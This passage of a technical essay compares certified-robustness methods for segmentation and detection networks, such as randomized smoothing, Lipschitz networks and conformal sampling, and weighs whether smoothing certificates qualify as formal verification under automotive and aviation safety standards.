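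At a radius of 0.17, SegCertify's accuracy more than doubles when the number of passes rises from 60 to 120. The minimum-sample condition τⁿ ≤ α/N, where n is the number of passes and N the number of pixels, explains the jump. With α = 0.001 and about a million pixels, 60 passes allow a threshold τ of at most 0.707. The radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(τ), so reaching 0.17 with 60 passes takes a noise level σ of at least 0.31. The smallest such level among the six that Massena and colleagues tried was 0.4. With 120 passes they could use a noise level of 0.2, which needs a threshold of 0.80 and at least 95 passes.

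With the Bonferroni correction, the share of samples that must agree is almost the same in both cases, 59 of 60 and 119 of 120. The low score of 38.91% is therefore mainly due to a base model working under twice as much noise. It is poor evidence against smoothing, which people would not normally run with so few samples. With 120 samples, SegCertify certifies 7.5 percentage points more of the image than the Lipschitz network and identifies the pixels that no attack within the radius can relabel.

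The Lipschitz network is faster, but probably by less than the factor of about 600 in the paper. The last two SegCertify runs differ by 60 passes but only 3 seconds, so most of the minute isn't spent running the network. Massena and colleagues attribute a significant part of that time to the p-values. With a lookup table for the p-values, 120 passes might take about 6 seconds, which would reduce the factor to about 60. Even the Lipschitz network takes 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia A100 data-centre card, long enough for a camera running at 30 frames a second to record three frames.

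### Where smoothing's lead comes from

SegCertify's higher accuracy could come from a tighter certificate or from a better base model, since an ordinary network doesn't have to satisfy the Lipschitz constraint. To separate these effects, Massena and colleagues ran SegCertify on their own Lipschitz network. They used 128 × 128 photographs of cats and dogs, a radius of 0.10 and the best noise level for each sample count. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples to beat the single-pass bound, and at that point it was about 2,000 times slower.

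On Cityscapes, where each method used a different network, 80 samples were enough at the same radius. The datasets differ, but the contrast suggests that most of smoothing's lead at low sample counts comes from being able to use a better network.

Constraining a network to be Lipschitz can lower its accuracy considerably. When Massena and colleagues trained both versions of DeepLabV3 for accuracy alone, the ordinary version reached a mean IoU of 65% on Cityscapes and the Lipschitz version 52%. The Lipschitz version's margins were still too small for useful certificates, so they certified a network trained with a loss that gives up some accuracy for larger margins. They acknowledge that Lipschitz networks struggle to match smoothed ones that use many samples or a diffusion denoiser.

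### Conformal intervals for segmentation

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, leave the network unchanged and test it on randomly altered images. They use conformal inference, a statistical method that turns a sample of past errors into a limit that a new error will probably respect. The basic version has six steps:

1. Choose a set of image changes, such as all those with an l2 norm up to 0.17, and a probability distribution over the set. In the Cityscapes test, every change in the set is equally likely.
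2. Draw a first batch of altered images and run the network on each. For every class score at every pixel, record the average and the largest deviation from it.
3. Draw a fresh batch of m altered images. In each one, divide every score's deviation by the largest deviation from step 2, and keep only the biggest ratio.
4. Sort the m ratios and pick one near the top.
5. Multiply all the deviations from step 2 by this ratio, which gives an interval for every score.
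6. Call a pixel robust if the interval for its predicted class lies entirely above the intervals for all other classes.

For Cityscapes, Hashemi and colleagues used 921 images in step 3 and picked the second-largest ratio. If more than 1% of all possible changes pushed some score outside its interval, the chance of seeing at most one such case among 921 would be below 0.1%. So with 99.9% confidence, at least 99% of random changes leave the labels of all the robust pixels intact at once. (The paper's table puts the confidence at 99.7%, but its formula gives 99.9%.)

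SegCertify has to correct for about two million tests. This method avoids the correction because step 3 reduces each altered image to a single number that covers every pixel.

The intervals can be too wide when many scores vary together. A second version maps each output to the nearest point in the region spanned by earlier outputs, then uses the conformal steps only to bound the remaining error. With 8,000 calibration images, this version took 18 minutes on average for street scenes from the CamVid dataset. The basic version did about as well on Cityscapes, so Hashemi and colleagues used it in the comparison with smoothing.

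### An attack too rare to sample

A worst-case guarantee covers every change within a set, whereas the conformal result is a distributional guarantee, which covers most changes drawn from a stated distribution.

Suppose a network labels a greyscale image of 10 × 10 pixels, and one pixel's label changes whenever the component of the image change along a particular pattern exceeds half the allowed radius. If every change within the radius is equally likely, about one in 26 million has this effect. A test of 921 random changes will almost certainly include none of these, and the resulting guarantee that at least 99% of changes are harmless is correct and very cautious. But an attacker who knows the pattern can add it at little more than half the allowed size and change the label every time, so a worst-case certificate for the full radius would be false.

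The gap between the effects of random and worst-case changes grows with image size. If a score depends linearly on the pixel values, the worst change moves it further than a random change of the same norm, by a factor of about the square root of the number of values. A full-size colour Cityscapes image has 6.3 million values, so the factor is about 2,500.

Smoothing also samples random noise, but its theorem extends the result to every change within the radius. No equivalent theorem covers a single run of the unchanged network, so Hashemi and colleagues can draw conclusions only about changes like those they sampled.

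### Is the comparison with SegCertify like for like?

Hashemi and colleagues used the same HrNetV2 model, 200 images and radii that Anani and colleagues used for AdaptiveCertify, and compared the share of pixels that each method left without a certificate.

| Radius | SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify | Conformal intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.064% |
| 0.41 | 12% | 9% | 0.073% |
| 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.076% |

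At the smallest radius, the conformal method leaves about a hundredth as many pixels uncertified as SegCertify, but it also perturbs the images far less. At σ = 0.25, SegCertify adds noise with an l2 norm of about 627 to each copy of the image, while the conformal method adds a random change with a norm of at most 0.17. Almost any network will keep its labels under a random change that small. This also explains why the number of pixels the conformal method leaves uncertified hardly changes when the radius grows fivefold.

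Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees differ, and suggest a robust form of conformal inference as future work. That would cover distributions close to the assumed uniform one, but not an attacker who always submits the single worst image. The table therefore compares methods that guarantee different things, and does not show that conformal inference defends better against attacks.

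### Verifying YOLO by sampling

Liu and colleagues give a distributional guarantee for unmodified YOLO detectors. They check that an object does not disappear, meaning that after non-maximum suppression at least one box with the right class still overlaps the true box by a chosen IoU. The perturbations they consider change each pixel value by at most one or two steps on the 0–255 scale. The method works on one object at a time.

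1. It runs the network on 30,000 random changes and records how far each raw output moves. It then draws 5,000 more and stretches all the recorded ranges by one common factor until they contain the new outputs too.
2. An exact solver searches these ranges for any combination of outputs that would make non-maximum suppression lose the object. If there is none, the object is certified.
3. If the solver finds a bad combination, 2,000 further samples serve to estimate how near the real outputs come to it. The method cuts a region around that combination out of the ranges, and the solver tries again.

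Because it fits one common factor, step 1 needs only about 2,000 samples for the stretching by the paper's formula, however many outputs the network has. Fitting a separate limit for each of 25,200 candidate boxes would take more than 11 million. With one round of step 3, the method takes 37,000 samples per object to establish, with at least 98% confidence, that the object survives at least 98% of random changes. Liu and colleagues report average verification times of 43 to 147 seconds on a server with eight graphics cards.

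For YOLO11x and changes of up to one step, 390 of 527 objects stayed detected throughout a million random changes, and the method certified 95% of those 390. About 1% of the certified objects disappeared in at least one of the million trials, which the guarantee allows. On 40 images from the group's own autonomous vehicles, with smaller changes, every certified object stayed detected.

Liu and colleagues' lower bounds on IoU differed from the gradient attack's result by 0.40 to 0.54 on average, compared with 0.44 to 0.59 for median smoothing's bounds. They take this to mean that their method is more precise.

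This comparison is also uneven, because the smoothed bound applies to the smoothed detector, while the attack's result serves as the reference for both bounds. The measure also ignores whether a bound lies above or below that result. A distributional bound can be correct and still lie above the IoU that a deliberate attack reaches, because the attack may be one of the rare changes the bound leaves out. A worst-case bound on the same detector would be a false certificate if it lay above that IoU.

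Liu and colleagues' estimate that smoothing would need 3.9 billion samples depends on the very low noise level they chose. Chiang and colleagues used much heavier noise, which let them certify a radius about 46 times larger with only 2,000 samples. The heavier noise reduced accuracy, a loss that Liu and colleagues avoid by leaving the detector unchanged. A distributional guarantee may be more useful for sensor noise, which is not chosen to exploit a detector's weaknesses, and Liu and colleagues state this as their purpose.

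### Deterministic verification of detectors

Deterministic methods prove a worst-case guarantee about the original network without sampling. Interval bound propagation, for example, starts with a range for every pixel value and calculates, layer by layer, the range that each later value in the network can take. *VerifIoU* (2024) extends this to a detector that draws one box around a runway. It turns the ranges of the box's coordinates into a guaranteed lower limit on IoU, and gets better results by bounding the IoU formula as a whole than by bounding each arithmetic operation in it separately. It leaves non-maximum suppression and YOLO for future work. According to Liu and colleagues, existing tools for detectors handle two or three convolutional layers followed by two or three linear ones, and even basic bound propagation through YOLO could take more than 5,000 GB of memory. For segmentation,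 Massena and colleagues note that verification competitions include only networks with fewer than a million parameters, whereas the HrNetV2 in the conformal test has 66 million.

### The guarantees side by side

| Method | Model covered | Type of guarantee | Failure probability | Passes per image | Largest network shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegCertify | Smoothed model | Worst case, l2 norm | 0.1% per image | 110 to 510 | HrNetV2 |
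| Median smoothing | Smoothed detector | Worst case, l2 norm | At most 0.008% per box | 2,000 | Mask R-CNN; YOLO11x at very low noise |
| Lipschitz network | The network itself, specially built | Worst case, l2 norm | None | 1 | DeepLabV3 type |
| Conformal intervals | Unchanged network | At least 99% of random changes | 0.1% | 921, plus the first batch | HrNetV2 |
| Sampling with exact suppression check | Unchanged detector | At least 98% of random changes | 2% per object | 37,000 per object | YOLO11x |
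| Interval bound propagation | Unchanged small detector | Worst case, a range for each pixel value | None | No sampling | A few layers, one box |

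## What the certificate asserts and how it can be wrong

Written out in full, SegCertify's certificate for one street scene is this statement:

> With probability at least 1 − α over the random noise drawn for certification, no perturbation with an l2 norm below R can change the smoothed model's label for any pixel it has labelled in this image.

For a smoothed detector, the last part becomes an interval that a box coordinate cannot leave. Each clause limits the guarantee.

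### The model, the image and the label

The certificate applies to the smoothed model, so a vehicle that runs the base model once per frame gets no guarantee. "This image" means the pixel values that reached the program. If an attacker has already altered the frame, the certificate covers changes to the altered frame. Each frame needs its own certificate.

The certificate rules out a change of label within its radius, but the label itself may be wrong. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. At σ = 0.25, the smoothing formula gives every image a radius of 0.17, although the smoothed classifier is right only when the image belongs to that class.

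A certified accuracy of 88% combines a proof that labels are stable with an ordinary estimate of how often stable labels are right, based on 100 recorded scenes. The 99.9% confidence applies only to the proof.

### How small the permitted change is

SegCertify's usual radius of 0.17 equals about 43 grey levels on the 0–255 scale. A change of that norm can move a single value by about 43 levels, or all 6.3 million values of a full-size Cityscapes image by about 0.02 levels each. A stored image holds only whole levels, so the smallest possible change to a value is one level. The certificate covers one-level changes to about 1,850 values at once, or one value in every 3,400.

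Many attackers limit the largest change to any single value instead of the l2 norm. Cullen and colleagues show how far a certificate in one norm protects against attacks measured in another. In an image with d values, an l2 radius of R guarantees protection against attacks with a per-value limit only if that limit is at most R/√d, which is again 0.02 levels on Cityscapes. Changing every value by one level, which a person would be unlikely to notice, gives an l2 norm of 9.8, about 58 times the certified radius.

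Stickers and camera movements also change the image by far more than the radius. If a sticker covers 50 × 50 pixels and changes each value by 100 levels, the change has a norm of about 34. If a slight camera movement changes 1% of the values by 10 levels each, the norm is about 10. These cases need other certificates. Masking defences, like the one for detectors described earlier, blank out parts of the image in turn, so that at least one version no longer contains the sticker. Camera-motion smoothing uses random camera movements instead of pixel noise, and its certificate covers a range of movements. Fischer and colleagues cite smoothing methods for patches and for geometric changes such as rotation, but each method covers only its own kind of change.

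### How often a certificate is false

The failure probability α applies to each image separately. A camera at 30 frames a second records 108,000 frames an hour, so at α = 0.001 an average of up to 108 of them could contain a false certificate.

Most of these errors would be slight. A pixel's certificate counts as false even if the true share of agreeing copies is at or just below the threshold τ. With 100 samples and τ = 0.75, a pixel in a full-size image needs 98 agreeing copies under the Bonferroni correction. The table shows how likely a pixel is to reach that count when its true share does not exceed τ.

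| True share of noisy copies | True radius at σ = 0.25 | Chance of 98 or more agreeing copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.70 | 0.13 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.50 | 0 | 4 × 10⁻²⁷ |

At a share of 0.50, another class could be about to overtake the top class. Even if all two million pixels were at that share, the chance of certifying any of them would be below 10⁻²⁰ per frame. The 0.1% allowance therefore consists almost entirely of cases where the certificate somewhat overstates the radius. The figure of 108 frames is also an upper limit, which a scene could approach only if nearly all its pixels were right at the threshold. A false certificate does harm only if someone also attacks that pixel.

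A designer can still make false certificates much rarer with only about twice as many samples. Suppose the chance of even one false certificate in an hour of driving with one camera must stay below 10⁻⁸, the order of magnitude that safety standards use for critical hardware failures. Dividing by the 108,000 frames in that hour gives an α of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ per frame. As with the pixel tests, adding the chances for each frame does not require the frames to be independent. The condition τⁿ ≤ α/N, where N is the number of pixels, then raises the minimum number of samples n at τ = 0.75 from 75 to 155. The next table extends the calculation to larger radii.

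| Radius at σ = 0.25 | Threshold τ | Minimum samples, α = 0.001 per frame | Minimum samples, 10⁻⁸ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.75 | 75 | 155 |
| 0.41 | 0.95 | 419 | 869 |
| 0.50 | 0.977 | 933 | 1,937 |
| 1.00 | 0.99997 | 678,000 | 1.4 million |

Making a false certificate ten billion times less likely only doubles the number of samples needed, because that number depends on the logarithm of α. Raising the radius from 0.17 to 1.00 multiplies the number of samples by about 9,000, because the threshold has to be very close to 1. With more noise, the larger radius would need fewer samples, but the base model would make more mistakes.

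### The same sum for boxes

Chiang and colleagues set the failure probability for each limit instead of for the whole image, and they describe no correction for the number of limits in a box or an image. Each limit holds with 99.999% confidence. A box has ten limits, two for each of its four coordinates and two for its label, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 0.01%. (The 0.008% given earlier counts only the eight coordinate limits.) In a scene with 20 boxes, the chance of at least one wrong limit is up to 0.2% per frame, or an average of up to 216 affected frames an hour at 30 frames per second.

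Bounding the number of false boxes takes more limits. The best version of the smoothed detector sorts boxes into 720 bins, one for each combination of 80 labels and 9 grid cells. In every bin, the procedure must establish that the next slot would stay empty under attack. This adds as many as 720 limits to the 200 for the 20 boxes, and the total failure probability reaches 0.9% per frame.

A Bonferroni correction would solve the problem without more samples. Each of the 920 limits needs a failure probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ to keep the chance of any wrong limit below 10⁻⁸ per hour. With 2,000 samples, the upper limit then moves from the 1,899th sorted value to the 1,938th. For a box edge with a standard deviation of 5 pixels under noise, the certified margin grows from about 8.2 to 9.3 pixels. The certificate also allows for fewer extreme outputs, 3% on each side instead of 5%, so some objects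 that the detector misses in a few noisy copies would lose their certificates.

### Rounding errors

All these sums assume exact arithmetic, properly random noise and a program without mistakes. The failure probability does not cover departures from these conditions.

Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) showed that rounding can make a computed radius slightly too large, so an adversarial example can exist just inside it. In one test, they found adversarial examples for 9,671 images of handwritten digits, then used a deterministic verifier to check whether the network was safe at those distances. The verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of the images, or 16%. They fix this with rounded interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a range guaranteed to contain the true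 value and takes the low end of the radius's range as the certified radius. On randomly generated linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate from about 50% to zero.

Jin and colleagues also reported breaking up to 21% of smoothing certificates, but that result is doubtful. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce it in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022). They object that the test appears to have counted an attack as successful whenever another class led the vote, even if the lead was not statistically significant. The attack also tried many variants of each image, so some would succeed by luck. The published numbers fit this explanation. At the noise level where the attack succeeded most often, its success rate fell from 21% with 100 samples to 5% with 10,000, but more samples should not remove a rounding error. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that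 they did not study how their success rate relates to the failure probability that smoothing allows.

Voráček and Hein found a different rounding problem that does affect smoothing. The theorem works because noisy copies of two similar images are hard to tell apart. But when a computer adds noise to a pixel value and rounds the sum, the last digits retain traces of the original value. A base model can use these traces to recognize the image behind the noise. Voráček and Hein built such a model, and the standard procedure certified it on 1,000 small test images at a radius of 3, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a dishonest company could use this trick to pass a certification test on known images. For the ordinary networks they tried, they found no substantial difference between standard certificates and corrected ones.

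Their correction rounds each noisy pixel value to a whole grey level. The program draws these whole numbers directly, using a table of probabilities computed in exact arithmetic. The rounding then counts as part of the base model, so the theorem applies. On 500 small images at σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 60.0%, compared with 60.2% for the standard procedure. SegCertify and the smoothed YOLOv3 predate the correction, but it should carry over to segmentation and detection because it changes only how the program makes the noisy copies.

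The corrected procedure's running time depends on whether it reuses noise across images. On ImageNet, it took 8.67 seconds per image when it used the same noise for all images, compared with 8.65 seconds for the standard procedure. With fresh noise for every image, it took 129 seconds, although Voráček and Hein attribute the slower sampling to the implementation.

### Reused noise, weak generators and coding mistakes

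Reusing noise across images is legitimate on a test set. Voráček and Hein note that each certificate remains valid with its stated probability, but the failures are no longer independent. One unlucky set of noise samples could produce false certificates for many images. On a vehicle, this could affect many frames in a row because successive frames are so similar.

Reusing stored noise is riskier when an attacker can learn it. The stated probability assumes that nobody chose the image to suit the noise. Someone who knows the noise could search for an image whose label happens to be stable on those noisy copies, and α would no longer limit the failure rate. A vehicle therefore needs noise that an attacker cannot predict, and the simplest way to get it is to draw new noise for every frame.

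Ordinary software generates pseudo-random numbers by applying a fixed calculation to a starting value. Voráček and Hein suggest cryptographically secure generators, whose output no practical statistical test can distinguish from true randomness. A faulty or manipulated generator could falsify certificates without any change to the network. If the noise had half its intended standard deviation, the base model would give more consistent answers. A pixel that just passed the 0.75 threshold would then have a guaranteed radius of 0.08, but the program would report 0.17. A secure generator does not help if an attacker can replace it, so engineers would also have to protect the software and check the noise that reaches the network.

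The base model's answer for one noisy copy must not depend on the copies before it. Voráček and Hein give an example of a model that breaks this condition by returning one class for its first million calls and the other class after that. A driving network that carries information from one frame to the next could break it less obviously, unless the program resets the network before every copy.

Small coding mistakes matter because the guarantees depend on exact counts. For example, the printed formula for the smoothed detector's limits is off by one position. Cullen and colleagues consider certification software still far from ready for deployment. They recommend rigorously checking both the code and the proofs behind it, as the developers of OpenDP, an open-source project for privacy-preserving data analysis, do.

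### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. Researchers usually present the radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which assumes that the image is clean and its label correct. A vehicle cannot confirm either assumption, and an attacked image can also receive a certificate. The certificate therefore does not show whether someone has tampered with the image.

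Certificates may help an attacker narrow the search for adversarial examples, because they show where none can exist. Cullen and colleagues would restrict access to certificates for this reason. They also expect words such as "guarantee" to make users complacent about other protections, which would turn certification into "security theater". They accept that a certificate can improve security without making it complete, but think misplaced confidence is more likely.

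A better reply follows from the theorem, because distance is the same in both directions. Suppose a vehicle receives a frame and certifies a pixel as "road" at a radius of 0.17. If the original frame is less than 0.17 away from the received one, "road" must also have a majority among noisy copies of the original. Apart from sampling errors, an attacker limited to changes below 0.17 therefore cannot have turned a "person" label into a certified "road". The vehicle can rely on this without seeing the original frame or detecting the attack. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant if the attacker is known to stay within the certified norm.

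Their concern about helping attackers also applies less to SegCertify. All labelled pixels share one radius, which the user fixes in advance, so an attacker learns little from the certificate beyond which pixels have no label.

However, nothing in a vehicle limits an attacker to changes within the radius. Someone who can change 1,850 pixel values by one level can probably change many more, so for street scenes Cullen and colleagues' conclusion holds at the radii certified so far. To cover an attack that changes every pixel value by one level, SegCertify would need a radius of 9.8. At τ = 0.95, that requires a noise level of about 6, or six times the range from black to white. The highest noise level in the segmentation results above was 1.0, and at that level more than half of the pixels in street scenes lost their labels, even with a diffusion denoiser.

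## Whether safety standards would count it as formal verification

A smoothing certificate combines a proved theorem with a measurement, the vote count over noisy copies of the input. Safety standards usually treat proof and measurement as different kinds of evidence, so a manufacturer who relies on a certificate must decide which to claim. No standards body appears to have ruled on randomized smoothing by name, so whether a certificate counts as formal verification depends on how the standards define that term and what other evidence they accept.

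### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software in cars. It defines "formal verification" as a proof that a system is correct against a specification written in formal notation. Part 6 of the 2018 edition, on software, lists formal verification among the methods for checking a software unit and recommends it at the two highest of four integrity levels, though not in its strongest category. A manufacturer can therefore comply without a formal proof.

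ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera system misreading an unusual scene. This is closer to how a segmentation network fails. Developers working to ISO 21448 can set numerical acceptance criteria, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour. Under UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles, developers choose their own methods and write a safety case, a structured argument that connects each safety claim to evidence.

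The newest of these documents is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, which applies to AI in series-production vehicles and addresses undesired behaviour of the whole vehicle. ISO says the document covers properties that can support "a convincing safety assurance claim", but not the details of specific AI methods such as deep neural networks. Fink, a researcher at CERN, counts it among the standards that recommend formal methods for high-risk systems, and describes those methods as "mathematically sound algorithms with clear semantics". Whether smoothing fits that description depends on what "sound" means.

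### ISO/IEC's line between demonstrating and proving

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals directly with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) is an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods. By June 2026, ISO/IEC had registered the final draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, for approval.

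ISO/IEC writes in Part 2 that statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system keeps its level of performance under varying conditions, but "proving it requires some form of formal analysis". The scope statements make the same distinction. Part 2 covers the use of formal methods to "prove" robustness properties, and Part 3 covers the use of statistical methods to "assess" them.

Part 2 describes the classical formal approach in three steps, which SegCertify meets only in part:

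1. Engineers define the system in a model that captures all its possible behaviours. SegCertify has an exact definition of the smoothed model, but learns about the network inside it only from a limited number of samples.
2. They state the requirement mathematically. SegCertify does this fully: no change with an l2 norm below R may give a labelled pixel a different class.
3. A formal method returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. SegCertify returns a certificate or an abstention. The abstention corresponds to the inconclusive result, and the procedure never produces a counterexample.

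Part 2 lists four methods: solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis and model checking. Solvers turn the network's calculations into constraints and search for a violation. Abstract interpretation carries sets of possible values through the network, as interval bound propagation does. The table of contents has no heading for randomized smoothing.

ISO/IEC's example of a formal question is whether a network's label for an image can change if someone modifies an arbitrary pixel. A complete answer must cover a colour pixel changing from black to white, a change of norm 1.73, but SegCertify's usual certified radius is only 0.17. Raising the radius to 1.73 for a full-size street scene at σ = 0.25 would take at least 10 trillion samples.

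Part 2 also links stability to correctness, unlike the smoothing theorem. Its stability criteria rely on existing information about the output the network should give, which engineers have for a labelled test set but not for the frames a vehicle records on the road.

### Aviation's soundness rule

Aviation has a stricter definition. DO-333, RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), sets out how developers of airborne software can use formal methods in place of some conventional verification. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) summarized the aim as evidence "at least as good as" that from the conventional approach.

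AbsInt, a company that sells program-analysis tools, reproduces the rule in *Relation to safety standards*. An analysis counts as formal only if it is sound, meaning it must never declare "a property to be true when it is not true". It need not be complete, so it may fail to prove many true properties. Urban (2024), in *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*, describes abstract interpretation as sound by construction but generally not complete. SegCertify's abstentions would therefore be acceptable under the rule, but its rare false certificates would not.

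The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tested formal methods on a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings, according to EASA's page for the April 2023 ForMuLA report. The project combined formal methods with "supporting statistical techniques" to check data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour. Cofer (2023), presenting the result for Collins, said it proposed formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for key certification objectives. EASA lists the tools' limited scalability as the main challenge, and a network that labels two million pixels is much harder to verify than a bearing estimator.

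*MLEAP* (Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, 2024), the report of a second EASA project, compared the three families of methods. It rated both statistical and formal methods as suitable for checking the stability of a trained model, the property that SegCertify certifies. It rated statistical methods unsuitable for reachability, the question of which states a system can get into over time, "since it requires strong guarantees". The ratings are the contractors' opinion and do not bind EASA, although EASA expects the project's findings to support its rulemaking on AI. On these ratings, a manufacturer would lose little by presenting a stability certificate as statistical evidence rather than as formal verification.

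### The case for calling it formal

Some researchers already describe smoothing in formal terms. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lists randomized smoothing alongside mixed-integer programming and satisfiability solving as a method behind "formal guarantees". *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses the same phrase for certified defences in general, before introducing smoothing.

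The argument for calling randomized smoothing formal verification is that its theorem is fully proved and covers every image change within the radius. The remaining uncertainty is sampling error, whose upper limit the user can set as low as 10⁻¹⁴ per frame with about twice the minimum number of samples. Few other sources of error in a driving system have a limit that is as explicit or as easy to lower.

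Deterministic tools can also be wrong. Voráček and Hein cite work showing that numerical errors led solver-based methods to issue false certificates. In aviation, developers have to qualify a tool by showing that it can be trusted, and NASA's *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report* examines soundness problems that could affect qualification in three categories of formal tools. A supporter could reasonably argue that a sampling error of 10⁻¹⁴ is negligible compared with the chance of a programming mistake in any verifier.

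Standards also accept probabilities in formal results. The methods in ISO/IEC's Part 2 include reachability analysis in non-deterministic environments. Belkacem and colleagues explain that this analysis uses probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a system is to reach a given set of states. They classify the method as formal even though its result is a probability.

### The case against

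The opposing argument is based on the soundness rule. By design, SegCertify can declare a pixel stable when it is not, because with a finite number of samples the chance of a false certificate can be very small but never zero. Deterministic verifiers have rounding errors, but developers can remove them, which is why Voráček and Hein call that problem "not fundamental".

SegCertify also differs from probabilistic model checking, which calculates a probability from a model of the system. The version Belkacem and colleagues describe gives an over-approximation, so the true probability of reaching a dangerous state is no higher than the reported one. SegCertify estimates the network's vote share from samples, and the estimate can be too high. The soundness rule allows a formal result to include a probability, but it doesn't allow any chance that the result itself is false.

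Sampling also makes the outcome depend on chance. In the full-size street scenes described earlier, a pixel whose class wins 97% of all noisy copies passes the test 42% of the time. Two engineers certifying the same image with the same network could therefore reach different results for that pixel. An engineer who repeats a failed run until it passes also invalidates the stated error limit. After ten attempts at α = 0.001, the chance of at least one false certificate can be as high as 1%, so an auditor would need a record of every attempt. Repeating a deterministic proof does not add this risk.

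Seferis and colleagues classify solvers, abstract interpretation and similar techniques as formal verification of the network, and treat smoothing as an alternative. They also suggest a way to avoid sampling. If formal verification shows that the base model gives one label throughout a region, then all noisy copies within that region must get the same label. This is impractical with Gaussian noise because, at σ = 0.25, a noisy copy of a street scene typically lies 627 from the original in l2 norm, so the verified region would have to be thousands of times wider than the radius of 0.17.

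### Which objections hold

A smoothing certificate covers only one image and applies to a modified model, but neither limit distinguishes smoothing from formal verification. ISO/IEC notes that engineers verify local properties, which concern changes to one sample input, more often than global ones, and that a local guarantee does not extend to other samples. Belkacem and colleagues say the same of most current methods but still consider local checks meaningful. The smoothed model is a well-defined function, so an engineer can verify it. The change of model matters only if the vehicle runs a different model from the certified one.

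The soundness objection is harder to answer. A supporter can restate the result as a claim that is always true, namely that the procedure issues a false certificate with probability at most 0.1%. Mathematicians can prove that claim, and a proof assistant could check the proof. But the claim is about the procedure, and the safety argument needs a fact about the pixels of a particular pedestrian. To establish that fact, the engineer has to accept on statistical grounds that this run did not produce a false certificate.

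Under DO-333's rule, the complete certificate is not formal verification. Under ISO/IEC's distinction, the theorem is a formal proof and the vote count is a statistical demonstration. At most, the certificate can accurately be called statistical evidence that a proof extends to every small change to the input.

That extension still sets it apart from ordinary statistical testing. Belkacem and colleagues warn that the high dimensionality of the input space quickly makes it impractical to sample exhaustively. SegCertify doesn't have to search the space of possible attacks, because the theorem covers all of them once the vote share is known. This is probably most like load-testing one beam and then using an equation from structural mechanics to predict strength. The equation is certain, but a mistaken measurement would make the prediction wrong.

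### A fragment of a safety case

A safety case shows how much the classification matters in practice. NASA (2024) compiled the kinds of evidence needed for learned components in aircraft. In a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues worked through an assurance argument for an AI system that aligns aircraft with a runway. Nobody appears to have published such an argument for a smoothed segmentation network. The illustrative fragment below uses SegCertify's published settings for full-size street scenes (σ = 0.25, τ = 0.75, 100 test samples and α = 0.001).

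**Hazard:** the vehicle hits a pedestrian because an attacker's change to the camera image made the pedestrian's pixels look like free road.

The claim is that an attacker whose change has an l2 norm below 0.17 cannot turn a pixel that the smoothed model would have labelled "person" into a certified "road" pixel.

| Part of the argument | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | If "road" wins more than 75% of all possible noisy copies of the received frame, it wins a majority on every frame less than 0.17 away | Proof |
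| Sampling record | Each certified pixel got the same class in at least 98 of 100 fresh copies, so the chance of any false certificate in the frame is at most 0.1% | Statistical evidence with a proved error limit |
| Noise | The program added independent Gaussian noise of the stated size, and the attacker could not predict it | Unsupported until engineers test and protect the generator |
| Arithmetic | Rounding does not break the theorem's assumptions | Unsupported for SegCertify as published, but provable with corrected noise |
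| Input | The received frame differs from the unaltered one by less than 0.17 | Unsupported |
| Correct labels | On unaltered frames, the smoothed model does not label pedestrians as road | Weak statistical evidence |
| Planner | The vehicle treats every unlabelled pixel as blocked | Unsupported here, but engineers could verify it in the planner's code |
| Timing | The labels arrive early enough for the vehicle to brake | Contradicted by the published running times |

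The first five rows support the claim through the previous section's argument that a certificate for the received frame also restricts the label on the unaltered frame. The last three rows connect the claim to the hazard.

Engineers could close several of the gaps with ordinary work. They can test the noise generator and protect it from tampering. They can also adopt the integer noise that Voráček and Hein designed to make the arithmetic exact. A rule that unlabelled pixels count as blocked is simple enough for conventional formal verification. The claim would then be much better supported, but it would still be statistical.

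The input assumption is much harder to support because it is difficult to name a realistic attacker who can alter the image but has to stay within the certified radius of 0.17. If the attacker tampers with the data between the camera and the computer, cryptographic authentication could detect any change, so the certificate would add little. Authentication does not help if the attacker puts a sticker on a road sign, but the sticker changes the image by far more than 0.17. Even ordinary sensor noise with a standard deviation of one grey level has a norm of about 9.8 on a full-size image.

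The evidence that labels are correct is also much weaker than the evidence that they are stable. Fischer and colleagues certified 100 street scenes and scored them by pixel and class. Suppose a similar test found no missed pedestrian in 100 independently chosen scenes. That would show, with 99.9% confidence, only that the model misses pedestrians in fewer than 6.7% of such scenes. This bound is too weak for a safety case, so a reviewer would have to reject the case even if they accepted every certificate as a formal proof.

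Reclassifying the sampling record from "statistical evidence" to "proof" would improve one row that is already among the best supported. The classification affects how the manufacturer describes the evidence and which objectives it can satisfy, but not whether the vehicle is safe from this hazard.

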